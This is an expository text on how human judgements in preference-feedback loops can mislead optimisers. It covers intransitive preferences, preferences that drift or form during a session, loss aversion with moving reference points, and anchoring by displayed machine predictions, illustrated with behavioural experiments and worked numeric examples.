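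Each student answered each question only once, so nobody knows whether a given student would have repeated the cycle. Tversky therefore asked his participants the same questions many times. He used five gambles, a to e. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00, and each step towards e lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the probability by 1/24, so e offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The cards showed the prize as a number but the probability only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to overlook the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to notice the larger difference between a and e and choose e.

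Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. They came once a week for five weeks and chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to keep them from remembering their earlier answers. He counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. By this definition, six of the eight had cycles, and the violations were significant by his test in five of those six.

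The student he listed first chose the larger prize in 75% to 85% of the choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Two of his 20 answers to the same question, picked at random, agreed only about 60% of the time on average. The gambles were close in value, which makes it hard to choose consistently, but the later rounds of a preference loop also compare options that are close in value.

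Tversky also tested 36 other students on the original gambles and on versions with different spacing. Thirteen showed the pattern with the original gambles, six when he widened the differences in probability, and eight when he narrowed the differences in the prize. The likelihood of a cycle therefore depends on how far apart the options are, which the optimiser controls in a feedback loop.

### Transitive preferences that vary from moment to moment

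Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reject the usual reading of these results. They describe a university teacher to whom a student offers two meeting places at a time, and who always picks the one nearer to her classroom that day. Her order of preference is A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. Over many meetings she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. This is a cycle by Tversky's definition, even though her preferences are transitive on any given day.

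The teacher's three orders match those in the portrait example, but they belong to different days instead of different criteria. The Bradley-Terry model gives equal scores in both cases, even though the teacher has a best meeting place for each day and the woman with the portrait has no best version on any day.

To tell such cases apart from real cycles, Regenwetter and colleagues use a condition called the triangle inequality. Whenever someone with a transitive order puts z above x, they must also put y above x or z above y. The share of occasions on which z beats x therefore cannot exceed the other two shares combined, which is the same as

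P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

For the teacher, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the highest value allowed. For someone who picks x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time and x over z only 70% of the time, the sum is 1.1, which no mixture of transitive orders can produce, even though their majority choices contain no cycle.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data, six of the eight students broke the condition, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened people and three sets of gambles, again asking about each pair 20 times. Of the 54 sets of answers, two broke the condition significantly, and both came from the same person. They concluded that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences.

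In their model, each answer correctly reflects the person's order of preference at that moment, but the order changes from one moment to the next. Nobody makes an error, so the summary sometimes given, "the cycles were noise", isn't quite right. The distinction matters for a feedback loop because the Thurstone model cannot reproduce the teacher's choices, however much noise it allows. If A beats B more than half the time and B beats C more than half the time, the model requires A to beat C more than half the time too.

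The reanalysis does not rule out cycles in the preferences of Tversky's students. The fourth student listed told Tversky that he took the larger prize when two gambles were close and the better odds when they were far apart. This rule fits his choices well and is intransitive, though he did not realise it. Yet his answers comfortably pass the test used by Regenwetter and colleagues (p = 0.25). They report that the test detects 76.6% of violations on average, but they calculated this for violations drawn at random from all possible patterns, many of them much more extreme than his. They accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also explain the data.

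Other researchers have mostly failed to find stable cycles. *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty* (2008) estimated error rates from repeated choices and found that very few people repeated an intransitive pattern. Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices between gambles fitted any rule of the type Tversky proposed. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that searches for the cycles predicted by several other theories also failed.

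Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, take the opposite side. They designed lotteries around a paradox that three dice can illustrate. Suppose the first die shows only the numbers 2, 4 and 9, the second 1, 6 and 8, and the third 3, 5 and 7, each equally often. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of nine cases. Someone who always picks the option more likely to give the higher number will therefore have circular preferences, and it is hard to call that a mistake.

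Stable cycles within one person are therefore probably uncommon, at least for gambles. None of these experiments used a preference loop, so whether cycles are equally uncommon there is an open question. A loop that refines a picture or a mesh shows people options that differ slightly on several criteria, the conditions under which May and Tversky expected cycles. Pooling many people's answers can also produce cycles, even if each person is consistent, which matters for language models trained on pooled comparisons.

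### When a person has no view

May, Tversky, and Regenwetter and colleagues all required participants to choose one option from every pair. Regenwetter and colleagues themselves criticise this method because it makes every answer look like a complete preference. They think it is unrealistic to assume that people always have a preference between gambles with complicated trade-offs. Someone with no preference may pick each option about half the time, and such answers easily form a cycle by chance.

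A small improvement to one of two options can show whether a person is indifferent between them or has no view on which is better. Suppose the woman is indifferent between a flattering portrait and a faithful one. If the loop makes the flattering one slightly sharper, she should now prefer it. If instead she has no view on how to weigh flattery against faithfulness, she will prefer the sharper flattering portrait to the original one but still be unable to rank either of them against the faithful one.

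No utility function can represent this. If she chooses 50-50 between the faithful portrait and the original flattering one, and also between the faithful portrait and the sharper one, all three must have the same utility, but the sharper one is better than the original. A fitted model would place the faithful portrait between the other two and treat the remaining mismatch as noise.

A single forced answer changes the optimiser's estimates considerably. If two very different settings each start with an estimated utility of 0 and a variance of 1, and σ = 1, the estimate for whichever portrait she picks rises to 0.40 and the other falls to −0.40. With the kernel from the first example, the estimate for a setting one unit away from the winner rises to 0.24. A guess changes these estimates as much as a firm conviction would, so the optimiser may spend the next few rounds exploring around a portrait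 she picked by chance.

Random guesses cancel out over a long session, but people who do not know what to choose may fall back on a habit, such as taking the picture on the left. If the interface always puts its newest proposal there, each new proposal wins, and the optimiser records steady progress when there is none.

Ou and colleagues discarded "I don't know" answers rather than turn them into a random order, partly because the extra noise could harm the optimisation. This avoids false data but loses the useful information that the person could not judge the pair.

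### Answers to a question the person no longer asks

When preferences drift, answers that were correct when given become misleading. Suppose a person compares a warm and a cool portrait in every round and picks the warm one in the first ten. She then remembers that the picture is for a passport application and picks the cool one from round eleven on. With w choices for warm and c for cool, the Bradley-Terry estimate of the utility gap is ln(w/c).

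After five rounds with the new goal, the gap is ln(10/5) = 0.69 in favour of warm. The model still predicts that she will pick the warm portrait 67% of the time, although she now never picks it. The two portraits are level after ten rounds, and the cool one moves ahead in the eleventh. A session limited to 20 rounds ends before the optimiser ranks the cool portrait first.

A real optimiser compares many different variants and doesn't follow this formula exactly, but it has the same problem as long as old answers count as much as new ones. The problem is worst for people who were consistent before they changed their minds, because their earlier answers provide the most evidence for the goal they abandoned.

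The timing of contradictions can help distinguish slips from a changed goal. Slips occur throughout a session, whereas a changed goal leaves two blocks of answers that are each consistent but contradict each other. A developer could look for such blocks, and some models allow the utility function to change over time. With only 20 answers, however, a change of goal in round eleven can be hard to tell from a run of slips, and an optimiser that discards old answers too readily has even less data to learn from.

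Frequent changes are even harder to handle. The teacher with three classrooms changes her order several times a week and returns to each one, so her latest answer may be a worse guide than one from last Monday. Recording the day would help her student more than giving recent answers more weight. For someone tuning photographs, the useful thing to record might be whether she is thinking of her family or an employer.

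### Preferences that form during the session

The explanations so far assume that people already have preferences, even if these are cyclical, incomplete or about to change. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference only when asked for it, and that the form of the question affects the result. In their experiments with bets, many people chose a high chance of a small prize over a low chance of a large one, yet asked for more money to give up the second bet. People focus more on the odds when choosing and more on the prize when naming a price, so neither answer is obviously their true preference.

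People's reactions to learning of their own cycles fit this view. Tversky's students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive. Bar-Hillel and Margalit report that people find evidence of intransitivity disturbing and become more willing to trade one criterion off against another once they notice they are in a cycle. The woman with the three portraits might then decide that skin tone matters most, which would give her a consistent order with A at the top. She did not have that order when the session began, and she might have decided otherwise if someone had asked her about sharpness first.

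If this is right, the formula p* = argmax h(M(p)) may have no definite answer at the start, because the search for the maximum of the rating function h would partly shape h itself. The loop can still converge, since a person who makes up her mind will begin to answer consistently and the parameters will settle. But a different sequence of variants might have led her to a different result that satisfied her equally.

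Some preferences are stable. Hardly anyone wants a portrait with a green face or a mesh with a hole in it, whatever the order of the questions. For many tasks the target is probably a range of results that excludes such obvious failures, and the preferences that people construct along the way determine where in that range they stop.

A developer could measure the size of the region by having each person tune the same photograph twice, some weeks apart and from different starting variants, and then compare the two results without knowing which was which. If both sessions end with nearly the same settings, the person had something like a stable utility function for the loop to find. If the results differ but she likes them equally, several end points are good enough, and asking for the single best one wastes rounds. A clear preference for one result would be troubling, because it would mean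 that in the other session she pressed "I'm satisfied" on a portrait she would have rejected had she seen the alternative.

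## Loss aversion and the moving reference point

A person's opinion of a variant can change even when the variant and her goal stay the same. A fairly good portrait may please her after five dull ones but disappoint her right after an excellent one. A utility function cannot express this change. Ou and colleagues think such disappointment contributed to the failures of their 3D-modelling loop. They attribute the disappointment to loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size.

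### How much more a loss counts

In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) argued that people value gains and losses rather than the state they end up in. If two investors both finish the year with $10,000, the one who started with $5,000 will probably be happier than the one who started with $20,000. The reference point is the state from which a person measures gains and losses.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated how strong the effect is. They had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure amounts of money, and fitted a value function to each student's choices. With the median estimates, the function is

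v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

A gain of 10 is then worth 7.6 and a loss of 10 is worth −17.1. Because the exponent is below 1, a gain of 20 is worth only 14.0, less than twice as much as a gain of 10.

The students' choices between coin flips suggest a similar loss weight without relying on the full formula. To accept an even chance of losing $25, the median student needed a possible win of $61. A possible loss of $100 required a win of $202, and a loss of $150 required $280. The students received a flat payment, so none of them risked any money.

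Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, extended the theory to choices that involve no gamble, such as choosing a photograph. The best-known evidence is the endowment effect, in which people often demand much more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, describe an experiment in which some students received a coffee mug and others could choose between a mug and money. Both groups were deciding whether to end up with the mug or the money, but the median owner wanted at least $7.12 for the mug, while the median chooser preferred the money once the amount reached $3.12.

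This comparison complicates the explanation of the 3D loop, because an artist who has seen a good mesh but not saved it resembles the choosers more than the owners. The mesh's disappearance counts as a loss only if seeing it was enough to move the artist's reference point. This is possible because, as Kahneman and colleagues note, expectations can also set the reference point, and someone using an optimiser may well expect each round to be as good as the last.

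In another experiment they describe, 56% of the students who had received a pen kept it when offered two chocolate bars in exchange, while only 24% of those who had not received one chose the pen over the chocolate. But the pen owners rated pens no higher in attractiveness than the other students did. If the same holds in a feedback loop, loss aversion will affect which variants people accept or give up more than it affects the scores they assign.

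### When the best variant so far becomes the reference

A made-up example shows what could happen to the scores if people did rate by gains and losses. In each round, a person sees one variant with a fixed quality between 0 and 100. She compares it with the best one she has seen before, starting from a reference of 50, and rates it 50 plus the gain or 50 minus twice the loss.

| Round | Quality | Reference point | Gain or loss | Rating |
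|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 70 | 50 | +20 | 70 |
| 3 | 60 | 70 | −10 | 30 |
| 4 | 65 | 70 | −5 | 40 |
| 5 | 68 | 70 | −2 | 46 |

The last variant is nearly the best of the five, but its rating is lower than that of the first, which is the worst. An optimiser that used these ratings as measures of quality would search near the first variant and avoid settings close to the last.

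The moving reference point causes this reversal even without loss aversion. If she counted losses only once, the ratings would be 50, 70, 40, 45 and 48, and the last variant would still score below the first. The double weight only makes the drop larger. Ratings can fall even when every variant is better than the one before. Qualities of 50, 70, 72 and 73 produce ratings of 50, 70, 52 and 51, because each score reflects the latest improvement rather than the level reached.

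The 3D-modelling software, however, used ratings only to order the four variants within a round. If all four share a reference point and differ only in overall quality, their order stays the same wherever that point lies. For example, variants of quality 58, 60, 65 and 68 receive ratings equal to their quality when the reference point is 50, and ratings of 26, 30, 40 and 46 when it is 70. Both sets of ratings produce the same six pairwise comparisons.

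Loss aversion might even make the variants easier to rank. The gap between the two best variants is 3 points with the lower reference and 6 with the higher one. If her judgement noise has a standard deviation of 6 points in both cases, then under the Thurstone model she has a 64% chance of ordering them correctly with the lower reference and a 76% chance with the higher one.

Ou and colleagues tested the mean rating of each round. A moving reference point can hold that mean down even while the variants improve and the optimiser receives the right comparisons. A drop in ratings could therefore explain why they found so few upward trends, but not why the search failed.

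The order is reliable only if the reference point stays the same during the round. Suppose she begins a round with a reference of 60 and gives the variant of quality 65 a score of 55. If 65 then becomes her reference, the variant of quality 68 gets only 53, and the software records the worse variant as the winner. Seeing all four variants side by side gives her a chance to notice and correct this.

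### Whichever portrait she starts from wins

The order can also change when variants differ on more than one criterion. Suppose portrait A scores 80 for flattery and 50 for faithfulness, and portrait B scores 60 and 70. Both total 130. She compares each portrait with her reference point on each criterion separately, counts losses double, and adds up the results.

| Reference point | Value of A (80, 50) | Value of B (60, 70) | Preferred |
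|---|---|---|---|
| A (80, 50) | 0 | −40 + 20 = −20 | A |
| B (60, 70) | 20 − 40 = −20 | 0 | B |
| Earlier favourite (90, 40) | −20 + 10 = −10 | −60 + 30 = −30 | A |
| Earlier favourite (50, 80) | 30 − 60 = −30 | 10 − 20 = −10 | B |

She keeps whichever of A and B is her reference point. The last two rows show that the reference point need not be on the screen. A flattering portrait from an earlier round makes her prefer A, and a faithful one makes her prefer B. An optimiser that uses only comparisons within a round does not receive the lower ratings in the first example, but it does receive this reversal. It may get "A beat B" in round three and "B beat A" in round eight, and treat the contradiction as noise, although what the loop showed her in between caused it.

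The woman with cyclical preferences, described earlier, could keep a loop running forever because some challenger always beat the current winner. Here the current winner is too hard to beat. Starting from A, she rejects any portrait that loses 20 points of flattery unless it gains more than 40 points of faithfulness. She would turn down one that scored 60 for flattery and 85 for faithfulness, although its total is 15 points higher than A's. Starting from B, she would accept the same portrait because it is no worse than B on either score. The loop can therefore settle quickly, but the result depends on where it began.

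Two findings reported by Kahneman and colleagues resemble the pattern in the table. In a survey, Californian electricity customers ranked six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% put their current combination first, and only 5.7% preferred the other group's less reliable service at a 30% discount. Among customers with frequent outages, 58.3% put their current combination first, and only 5.8% preferred the more reliable service for 30% more. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that the customers with frequent outages may have learned to cope with them.

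The other finding corresponds to the last two rows, where the reference is neither A nor B. People imagined leaving a training job and choosing between two new ones. One had a 20-minute commute and limited contact with others, and the other had a 60-minute commute and moderately sociable work. When the training job had been isolated but only ten minutes away, 70% chose the job with the short commute. When it had been very sociable but 80 minutes away, only 33% did. Keeping the old job was not an option, so reluctance to leave it cannot explain the difference. But a preference for small changes could explain it, because the more popular job in each version was also the one more like the old job.

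### Refusing to accept a slightly worse result

Loss aversion can also affect the decision to stop. Suppose the variant of quality 70 has gone and the screen shows one of quality 68. She is sure that one more round would bring back the 70, but the wait and the extra judging would take effort that she counts as 3 points. She would accept the 68 if she counted the 2-point loss at face value, but if loss aversion doubles it to 4 points, she goes on.

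This assumes that the effort doesn't feel like a loss to her. If it does, it also counts double, as 6 points, and she stops. Kahneman and colleagues report that buyers do not treat money spent on normal purchases as a loss, and perhaps people regard ordinary effort the same way.

In practice, she can't be sure that the 70 will return. If the machine proposed variants at random, the chance that none of the next m would beat the best of the first n would be n/(n + m), because the best of all n + m variants is equally likely to be in any position. An average session in the 3D lab study covered about 20 variants. After 20 random variants, another 20 would have only an even chance of including a better one. An optimiser should do better, but someone who insists on matching a lost favourite may still need more rounds than she is willing to complete.

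If she can still select the 70, loss aversion has the opposite effect. She keeps it and turns down variants that are better in some ways and worse in others. Ou and colleagues use loss aversion to explain both why artists become more critical after good results and why they hold on to mediocre variants rather than explore riskier ones. An explanation that covers both refusing to settle and settling too soon is hard to refute unless it also predicts when each will happen. The favourite's availability would be a reasonable predictor, and researchers could test this by letting only half of the participants return to saved variants.

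### The dispute over loss aversion

Some researchers doubt that losses generally count for more than gains. Gal and Rucker (2017) reviewed the evidence in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* and concluded that it does not support this claim. Gal points out in *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy*, in Scientific American, that price increases do not affect consumers' behaviour more than price cuts do. Some critics attribute findings such as the endowment effect to status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Simonson and Kivetz (2018) called Gal and Rucker's conclusion overstated in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, but found their overall message worthwhile.

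Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put the 1979 study's questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and reproduced the results for 94% of them, though often with smaller effects. The replication supports the claim that people respond differently to gains and losses, but it does not measure whether a loss counts twice as much as a gain. The questions mostly tested other parts of the theory, such as the preference for certain gains and the excessive weight people give to small probabilities.

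Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (*Moderating Loss Aversion*, 2020) tested that claim more directly, with 17,720 people in five samples. In the first, 360 German-speaking car buyers decided whether to accept coin flips that would win them €6 or lose them between €2 and €7. Someone who accepted a possible loss of €2 but refused one of €3 received a loss weight of 6/3 = 2. The buyers also named prices at which they would buy and sell a model car, with real transactions at stake. Across the five samples, people were loss averse at every level of knowledge and experience, but those who knew more were less so. For instance, buyers who knew a lot about fuel economy were less loss averse about it, but not about comfort.

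Some critics argue that loss aversion weakens or reverses when little is at risk, and a slightly worse photograph is a very small loss. A coin flip for €6 is therefore a closer comparison than a gamble for hundreds of dollars, though it is still a choice about money.

If experts are less loss averse, they should find it easier to accept a result, yet in the 2023 study by Ou, Mayer and Butz, satisfaction fell as expertise rose. This counts against the idea that loss aversion was the main source of dissatisfaction in these loops, but not conclusively, because the study did not measure loss aversion and its "experienced" participants had little experience. Mrkva and colleagues also cite mixed earlier results, including one in which experienced stock and option traders were more loss averse than beginners.

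The dispute matters more for some of the predicted failures than for others. The falling ratings in the first example need only a moving reference point, so that prediction would hold even if Gal and Rucker were entirely right. The reversal between A and B requires a loss weight above 1, because with a weight of exactly 1 she would be indifferent between the two portraits from every reference point in the table. A strong status quo bias could still make her keep whichever portrait she had, but it would not explain why an earlier favourite that is no longer available changes which of the two she prefers.

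### Other reasons for a low rating

In their conference talk, Ou and colleagues illustrate loss aversion with the remark "I've seen better results before, but the results are getting worse and worse". The remark could simply be accurate, since exploration sometimes produces worse variants, and the round after an unusually good one is likely to be worse anyway.

Contrast is another possible explanation, since a variant may look worse after a good one and better after a bad one. With losses weighted double, a variant of quality 60 receives a rating of 60 when the reference is 50, 50 when it is 60, and 30 when it is 70. The better reference lowers the rating by 20 points, while the worse one raises it by only 10. Simple contrast would produce symmetrical ratings, such as 60, 50 and 40. Researchers could distinguish the two by showing the same photograph to three groups, one after a worse photograph,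 one after an equally good one and one after a better one.

Ou and colleagues' suggestion of diminishing returns conflicts with their explanation based on loss aversion, at least if both use the same reference point. With the estimated value function, a 2-point improvement is worth 1.84 from the reference point but only 1.22 from 20 points above it. Small improvements therefore lose their appeal only if the reference point stays near the starting level, whereas a near-miss feels like a loss only if the reference point has moved up to the best variant. Higgins and Liberman (2018) suggest in *The Loss of Loss Aversion: Paying Attention to Reference Points* that people may have several reference points at once, so someone could use both. But a theory that lets people switch between reference points freely can explain almost any rating.

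Fatigue could also lower ratings, or just make them careless. Each participant in the 3D lab study completed ten sessions in about 90 minutes. Varying the order of the models kept fatigue from favouring one model over another, but round five always came after round one, so fatigue and the influence of earlier variants increased together within each session. Each of the five models appeared in two sessions. Comparing only the first rounds of the five sessions that introduced a new model would help separate the two effects, because the participant had not yet seen any variants of that model. If those ratings also fell over the 90 minutes, the variants seen within a session could not fully explain the decline.

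Marks might also fall because participants had learned what the software could do. Someone who has never simplified a mesh has little idea what deserves an "excellent", but she has a better idea after five models. Giving lower marks is then a sensible correction, and so is rejecting a 60 once she knows that a 70 is possible. A break would help separate this from fatigue, since a rested participant would keep her new standards.

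Her standards can rise, or her reference point can move, without changing which variant she would choose. Suppose that in the first example she gave the first variant a 50 and the fifth a 46. The loop could display both for her to choose between. If she picks the fifth, the scores misrepresented a preference that had not changed.

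## How displayed outputs pull later judgements

Many systems show people a predicted or suggested value along with the item they are judging. A film site prints a predicted rating beside each film, labelling software suggests a label, and a photo editor may open with its sliders already set. People's answers tend to move towards the displayed value, so a loop that treats those answers as people's own opinions is partly learning from its own outputs. This is feedback contamination, in which human feedback reflects earlier machine outputs but is counted as independent evidence.

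### Three mental shortcuts

Ou and colleagues partly blamed the failures of their loop on anchoring, availability and representativeness. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described these three shortcuts in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, arguing that people use them to simplify difficult estimates, usually with good results but sometimes with large and predictable errors.

Anchoring means starting from an initial value and adjusting it too little. A machine can trigger it only by supplying a value on the same scale as the answer before the person has settled on one. A predicted rating of 4.5 stars does this, and so does a preset slider, which the person adjusts from its starting position. A picture without a number does not, but people can also produce their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which equals 40,320. The median answer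 was 2,250, and it was only 512 among students who saw the same numbers in ascending order. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted the result too little. In the same way, the score someone gives to the first variant in a round may anchor the scores of the other three.

Availability means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who heard a list of names thought it contained more women than men if the women were more famous, and more men if the men were. A machine output that is easier to remember than the others can have the same effect when someone estimates how often something happens. An artist who sees one mesh with a spectacular hole may conclude that the software often tears surfaces, even if the other 19 meshes were intact.

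In an experiment on representativeness, or judging by resemblance, participants read short descriptions of people and estimated how likely each person was to be an engineer. Some believed the descriptions came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others believed the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, but their estimates were nearly the same. In a feedback loop, people may similarly overrate an output because it looks like a typical good result. If a 3D model is smooth and evenly lit, like professional work, a viewer may assume that its back is sound too, however often the software gets the back wrong. People also expect small samples to resemble the process that produced them, so an artist might write off an optimiser after one poor gallery of four.

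These experiments concerned quantities and probabilities, not taste. Ou and colleagues did not measure availability or representativeness in their loop, so those two explanations rest on analogy. But there is direct evidence that anchoring affects what people say they like.

### A weight for the displayed value

The strength of the pull can be written as a single number, the anchoring weight w:

stated judgement = (1 − w) × own judgement + w × displayed value

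The weight w measures how far the display pulls a person's judgement, from 0 if she ignores it to 1 if she copies it. For example, if she would have given a photograph 60 points on her own and the screen shows 80, then with w = 0.25 she gives it 65.

Nobody can observe what she would have said without the display once she has seen it. Researchers therefore divide people into groups at random and show each group a different value. The groups' own judgements should be about the same on average, so

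w = difference between the groups' answers / difference between the displayed values

Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. The participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65, so w = (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or about 0.36. The formula also implies that people would have estimated about 34 without the wheel.

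The same average weight can result from very different behaviour. A w of 0.25 may mean that everyone moved a quarter of the way towards the displayed number, or that a quarter of the people copied it and the rest ignored it.

### False predictions for films, television and jokes

In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues asked users of a film recommender to rerate films they had already rated. The new ratings were close to the old ones when the screen showed no prediction, but moved towards a displayed "prediction" set one point above or below the user's original rating. Joseph Konstan, one of the researchers, said in innovations-report's *Good ratings gone bad* that a deceptive system gains some influence in the short term but loses trust in the long term.

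These users were recalling films they had seen some time ago, so the number may have filled a gap in their memory. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues ruled that out by having people rate something they had just watched or read.

In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy. Most of them saw a message claiming that a recommender system had predicted they would rate it 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5, but the researchers had assigned these numbers at random. Some saw the message before the episode and others after it, and some versions of the message added that the system was at an early stage of development. A control group saw no prediction and rated the episode 3.22 on average.

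The second experiment, with 197 people, used a real recommendation algorithm to choose a programme that each participant had not seen. Participants saw the algorithm's prediction either unchanged or shifted up or down by 1.5 points. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes next to predictions, most of which the researchers had shifted by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

The weights below are calculated from the published averages, or medians for the wheel. For the shifted predictions, each answer is the difference between the person's rating and the algorithm's true prediction.

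| Display | Low and high value | Average answers | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel of fortune | 10 and 65 | 25 and 45 | 0.36 |
| TV rating, shown before viewing | 1.5 and 4.5 | 2.78 and 3.48 | 0.23 |
| TV rating, shown after viewing | 1.5 and 4.5 | 2.88 and 3.43 | 0.18 |
| TV rating from a system "in early development" | 1.5 and 4.5 | 2.83 and 3.08 | 0.08 |
| Real TV prediction, shifted | −1.5 and +1.5 | −0.12 and +0.40 | 0.17 |
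| Real joke prediction, shifted | −1.5 and +1.5 | −0.53 and +0.53 | 0.35 |

Whether people saw the number before or after the episode made no significant difference. Adomavicius and colleagues infer that the number affects people when they decide on a rating and does not change how much they enjoy the programme. With about 30 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

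*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) describes the effect in the joke experiment as continuous and linear, growing with the size of the shift. The effect also varied widely between people. The correlation between the shift and the rating averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so a loop that used the same w for everyone would misestimate the effect for many users.

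In the television experiment with real predictions, people who saw the unchanged prediction gave almost the same average rating as people who saw none. The formula implies this result, because a displayed value close to a person's own judgement can barely shift it. A developer who compared average ratings with and without accurate predictions would find almost no difference and might conclude that users ignore the predictions.

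The pull also makes the system look more accurate than it is. Suppose it predicts 4 stars for a film that she would have given 3. With w = 0.35 she gives it 3.35, so an error of a full star is measured as 0.65. These shifted ratings then become training data, although *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* explores ways to correct them afterwards.

Using only the order of the ratings, as the 3D-modelling software did, protects a loop against an anchor that all variants share, but not when each variant is shown with its own predicted rating. Suppose someone would give photograph A 70 points and photograph B 65 without seeing a prediction, but the screen predicts 50 for A and 80 for B. If the prediction has a weight of w = 0.35 in the final rating, A gets 63 and B gets about 70. The optimiser records that B beat A, as predicted, and its estimated uncertainty falls, although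 the person's own ratings would have contradicted the prediction.

### Evidence, effort or bias

Moving towards a machine's answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the answer may be good evidence. If a person and a machine both estimate the same quantity, and their errors are independent and average out to zero, the most accurate combination gives the machine a weight of

w = (person's error variance) / (person's error variance + machine's error variance)

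The right weight on the machine's output is 0.5 if the person and the machine are equally accurate, and 0.2 if the machine's typical error is twice the person's. The weight of 0.35 in the joke experiment would be right if the machine's typical error were about 1.4 times the person's.

Tversky and Kahneman's participants watched a wheel of fortune produce the number, so they should have given it zero weight. Their w of 0.36 is therefore bias. But they had to consider the number because they were asked whether the answer was higher or lower, whereas users can ignore a predicted rating in the corner of a screen.

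The effect of false predictions in the recommender experiments is weaker evidence of bias, because the participants did not know the predictions were false. They had rated dozens of programmes before the prediction appeared, so they had some reason to think the system could predict their taste. Someone wavering between 3 and 3.5 stars might sensibly take the prediction into account. These experiments show that the displayed predictions changed the ratings, but not that the participants were wrong to use them.

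If people treat a prediction as evidence, they should give it less weight when its source is less reliable. The weight fell from 0.23 to 0.08 when the message described the system as being in early development. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on perceived reliability and is not purely numerical. However, finding a significant effect with only one of the two messages does not establish that the effects differ. The high and low ratings were 0.70 points apart with the confident message and 0.25 with the tentative one. The difference of 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.35, so it could easily be due to chance.

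People may also accept a suggestion because it saves effort. Confirming a suggested label takes one click, while working out a new one may take a minute. One way to test this explanation is to pay people for accuracy, which gives them more reason to make the effort. Tversky and Kahneman found that such payments did not reduce anchoring, so laziness is an unlikely explanation for the wheel experiment. It is more plausible in labelling work, where it should produce signs such as answers that match the suggestion exactly, come unusually fast and become more common later in the session.

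Another approach is to record each person's judgement before and after the suggestion appears. The first answer supplies the "own judgement" in the formula, so researchers can calculate the shift for every case and person. Effort now works against the machine, because keeping the first answer costs nothing. People may also stick to an answer they have already given, in which case this design underestimates the pull in ordinary use. (Asking for the first judgement is also a possible remedy.)

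### Advice that contradicts the person

Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, ran experiments with 901 participants in total. In the main experiment, people judged whether someone in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted a second date. They answered, saw the machine's advice and answered again. For the first 25 cases, they learned whether they and the machine had been right. For the next 25, they got no feedback but gained or lost ten cents per answer.

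The researchers created the advice by adding errors to the correct answers. Some machines erred on the cases that most people get wrong, some on the cases that most people get right, and some at random, but all were equally accurate. Participants found the machines with human-like errors more useful, accurate and predictable, and were more likely to change their answer when such a machine disagreed with them.

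This apparent bias in favour of familiar mistakes may be partly reasonable. Suppose that in a yes-or-no task, a machine is right in 84 of 100 cases and a person in 64. Exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the machine must be right in 20 more of those cases than the person. If they disagree in 30 cases, the machine is right in 25 of them (83%). If they disagree in 50, it is right in 35 (70%). A machine with human-like errors disagrees with the person less often, so it is more likely to be right when it does.

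That argument works only if the machine is more accurate than the person. If they are equally accurate, each is right in half of their disagreements, whatever kind of mistakes the machine makes. Some of the machines in the experiments were only as accurate as a majority vote of people, and a general preference for human-like errors is harder to justify for those machines. Participants could still have had good reasons for that preference in individual cases, for example if a machine labelled an obviously elderly man a teenager.

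The machines with unfamiliar errors nevertheless had more influence overall, because they disagreed more often. As a hypothetical example, a machine that disagrees in 50 cases and persuades people in 30% of them changes 15 answers, while one that disagrees in 30 cases and persuades people in 40% of them changes 12. A developer measuring a machine's influence on people's judgements therefore needs to count both the disagreements and the share in which people give way.

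### When people turn against the machine

Seeing a machine err can also make people rely on it too little. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human after watching both make the same mistake. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Its opposite is automation bias, in which people follow a machine despite available evidence that it is wrong.

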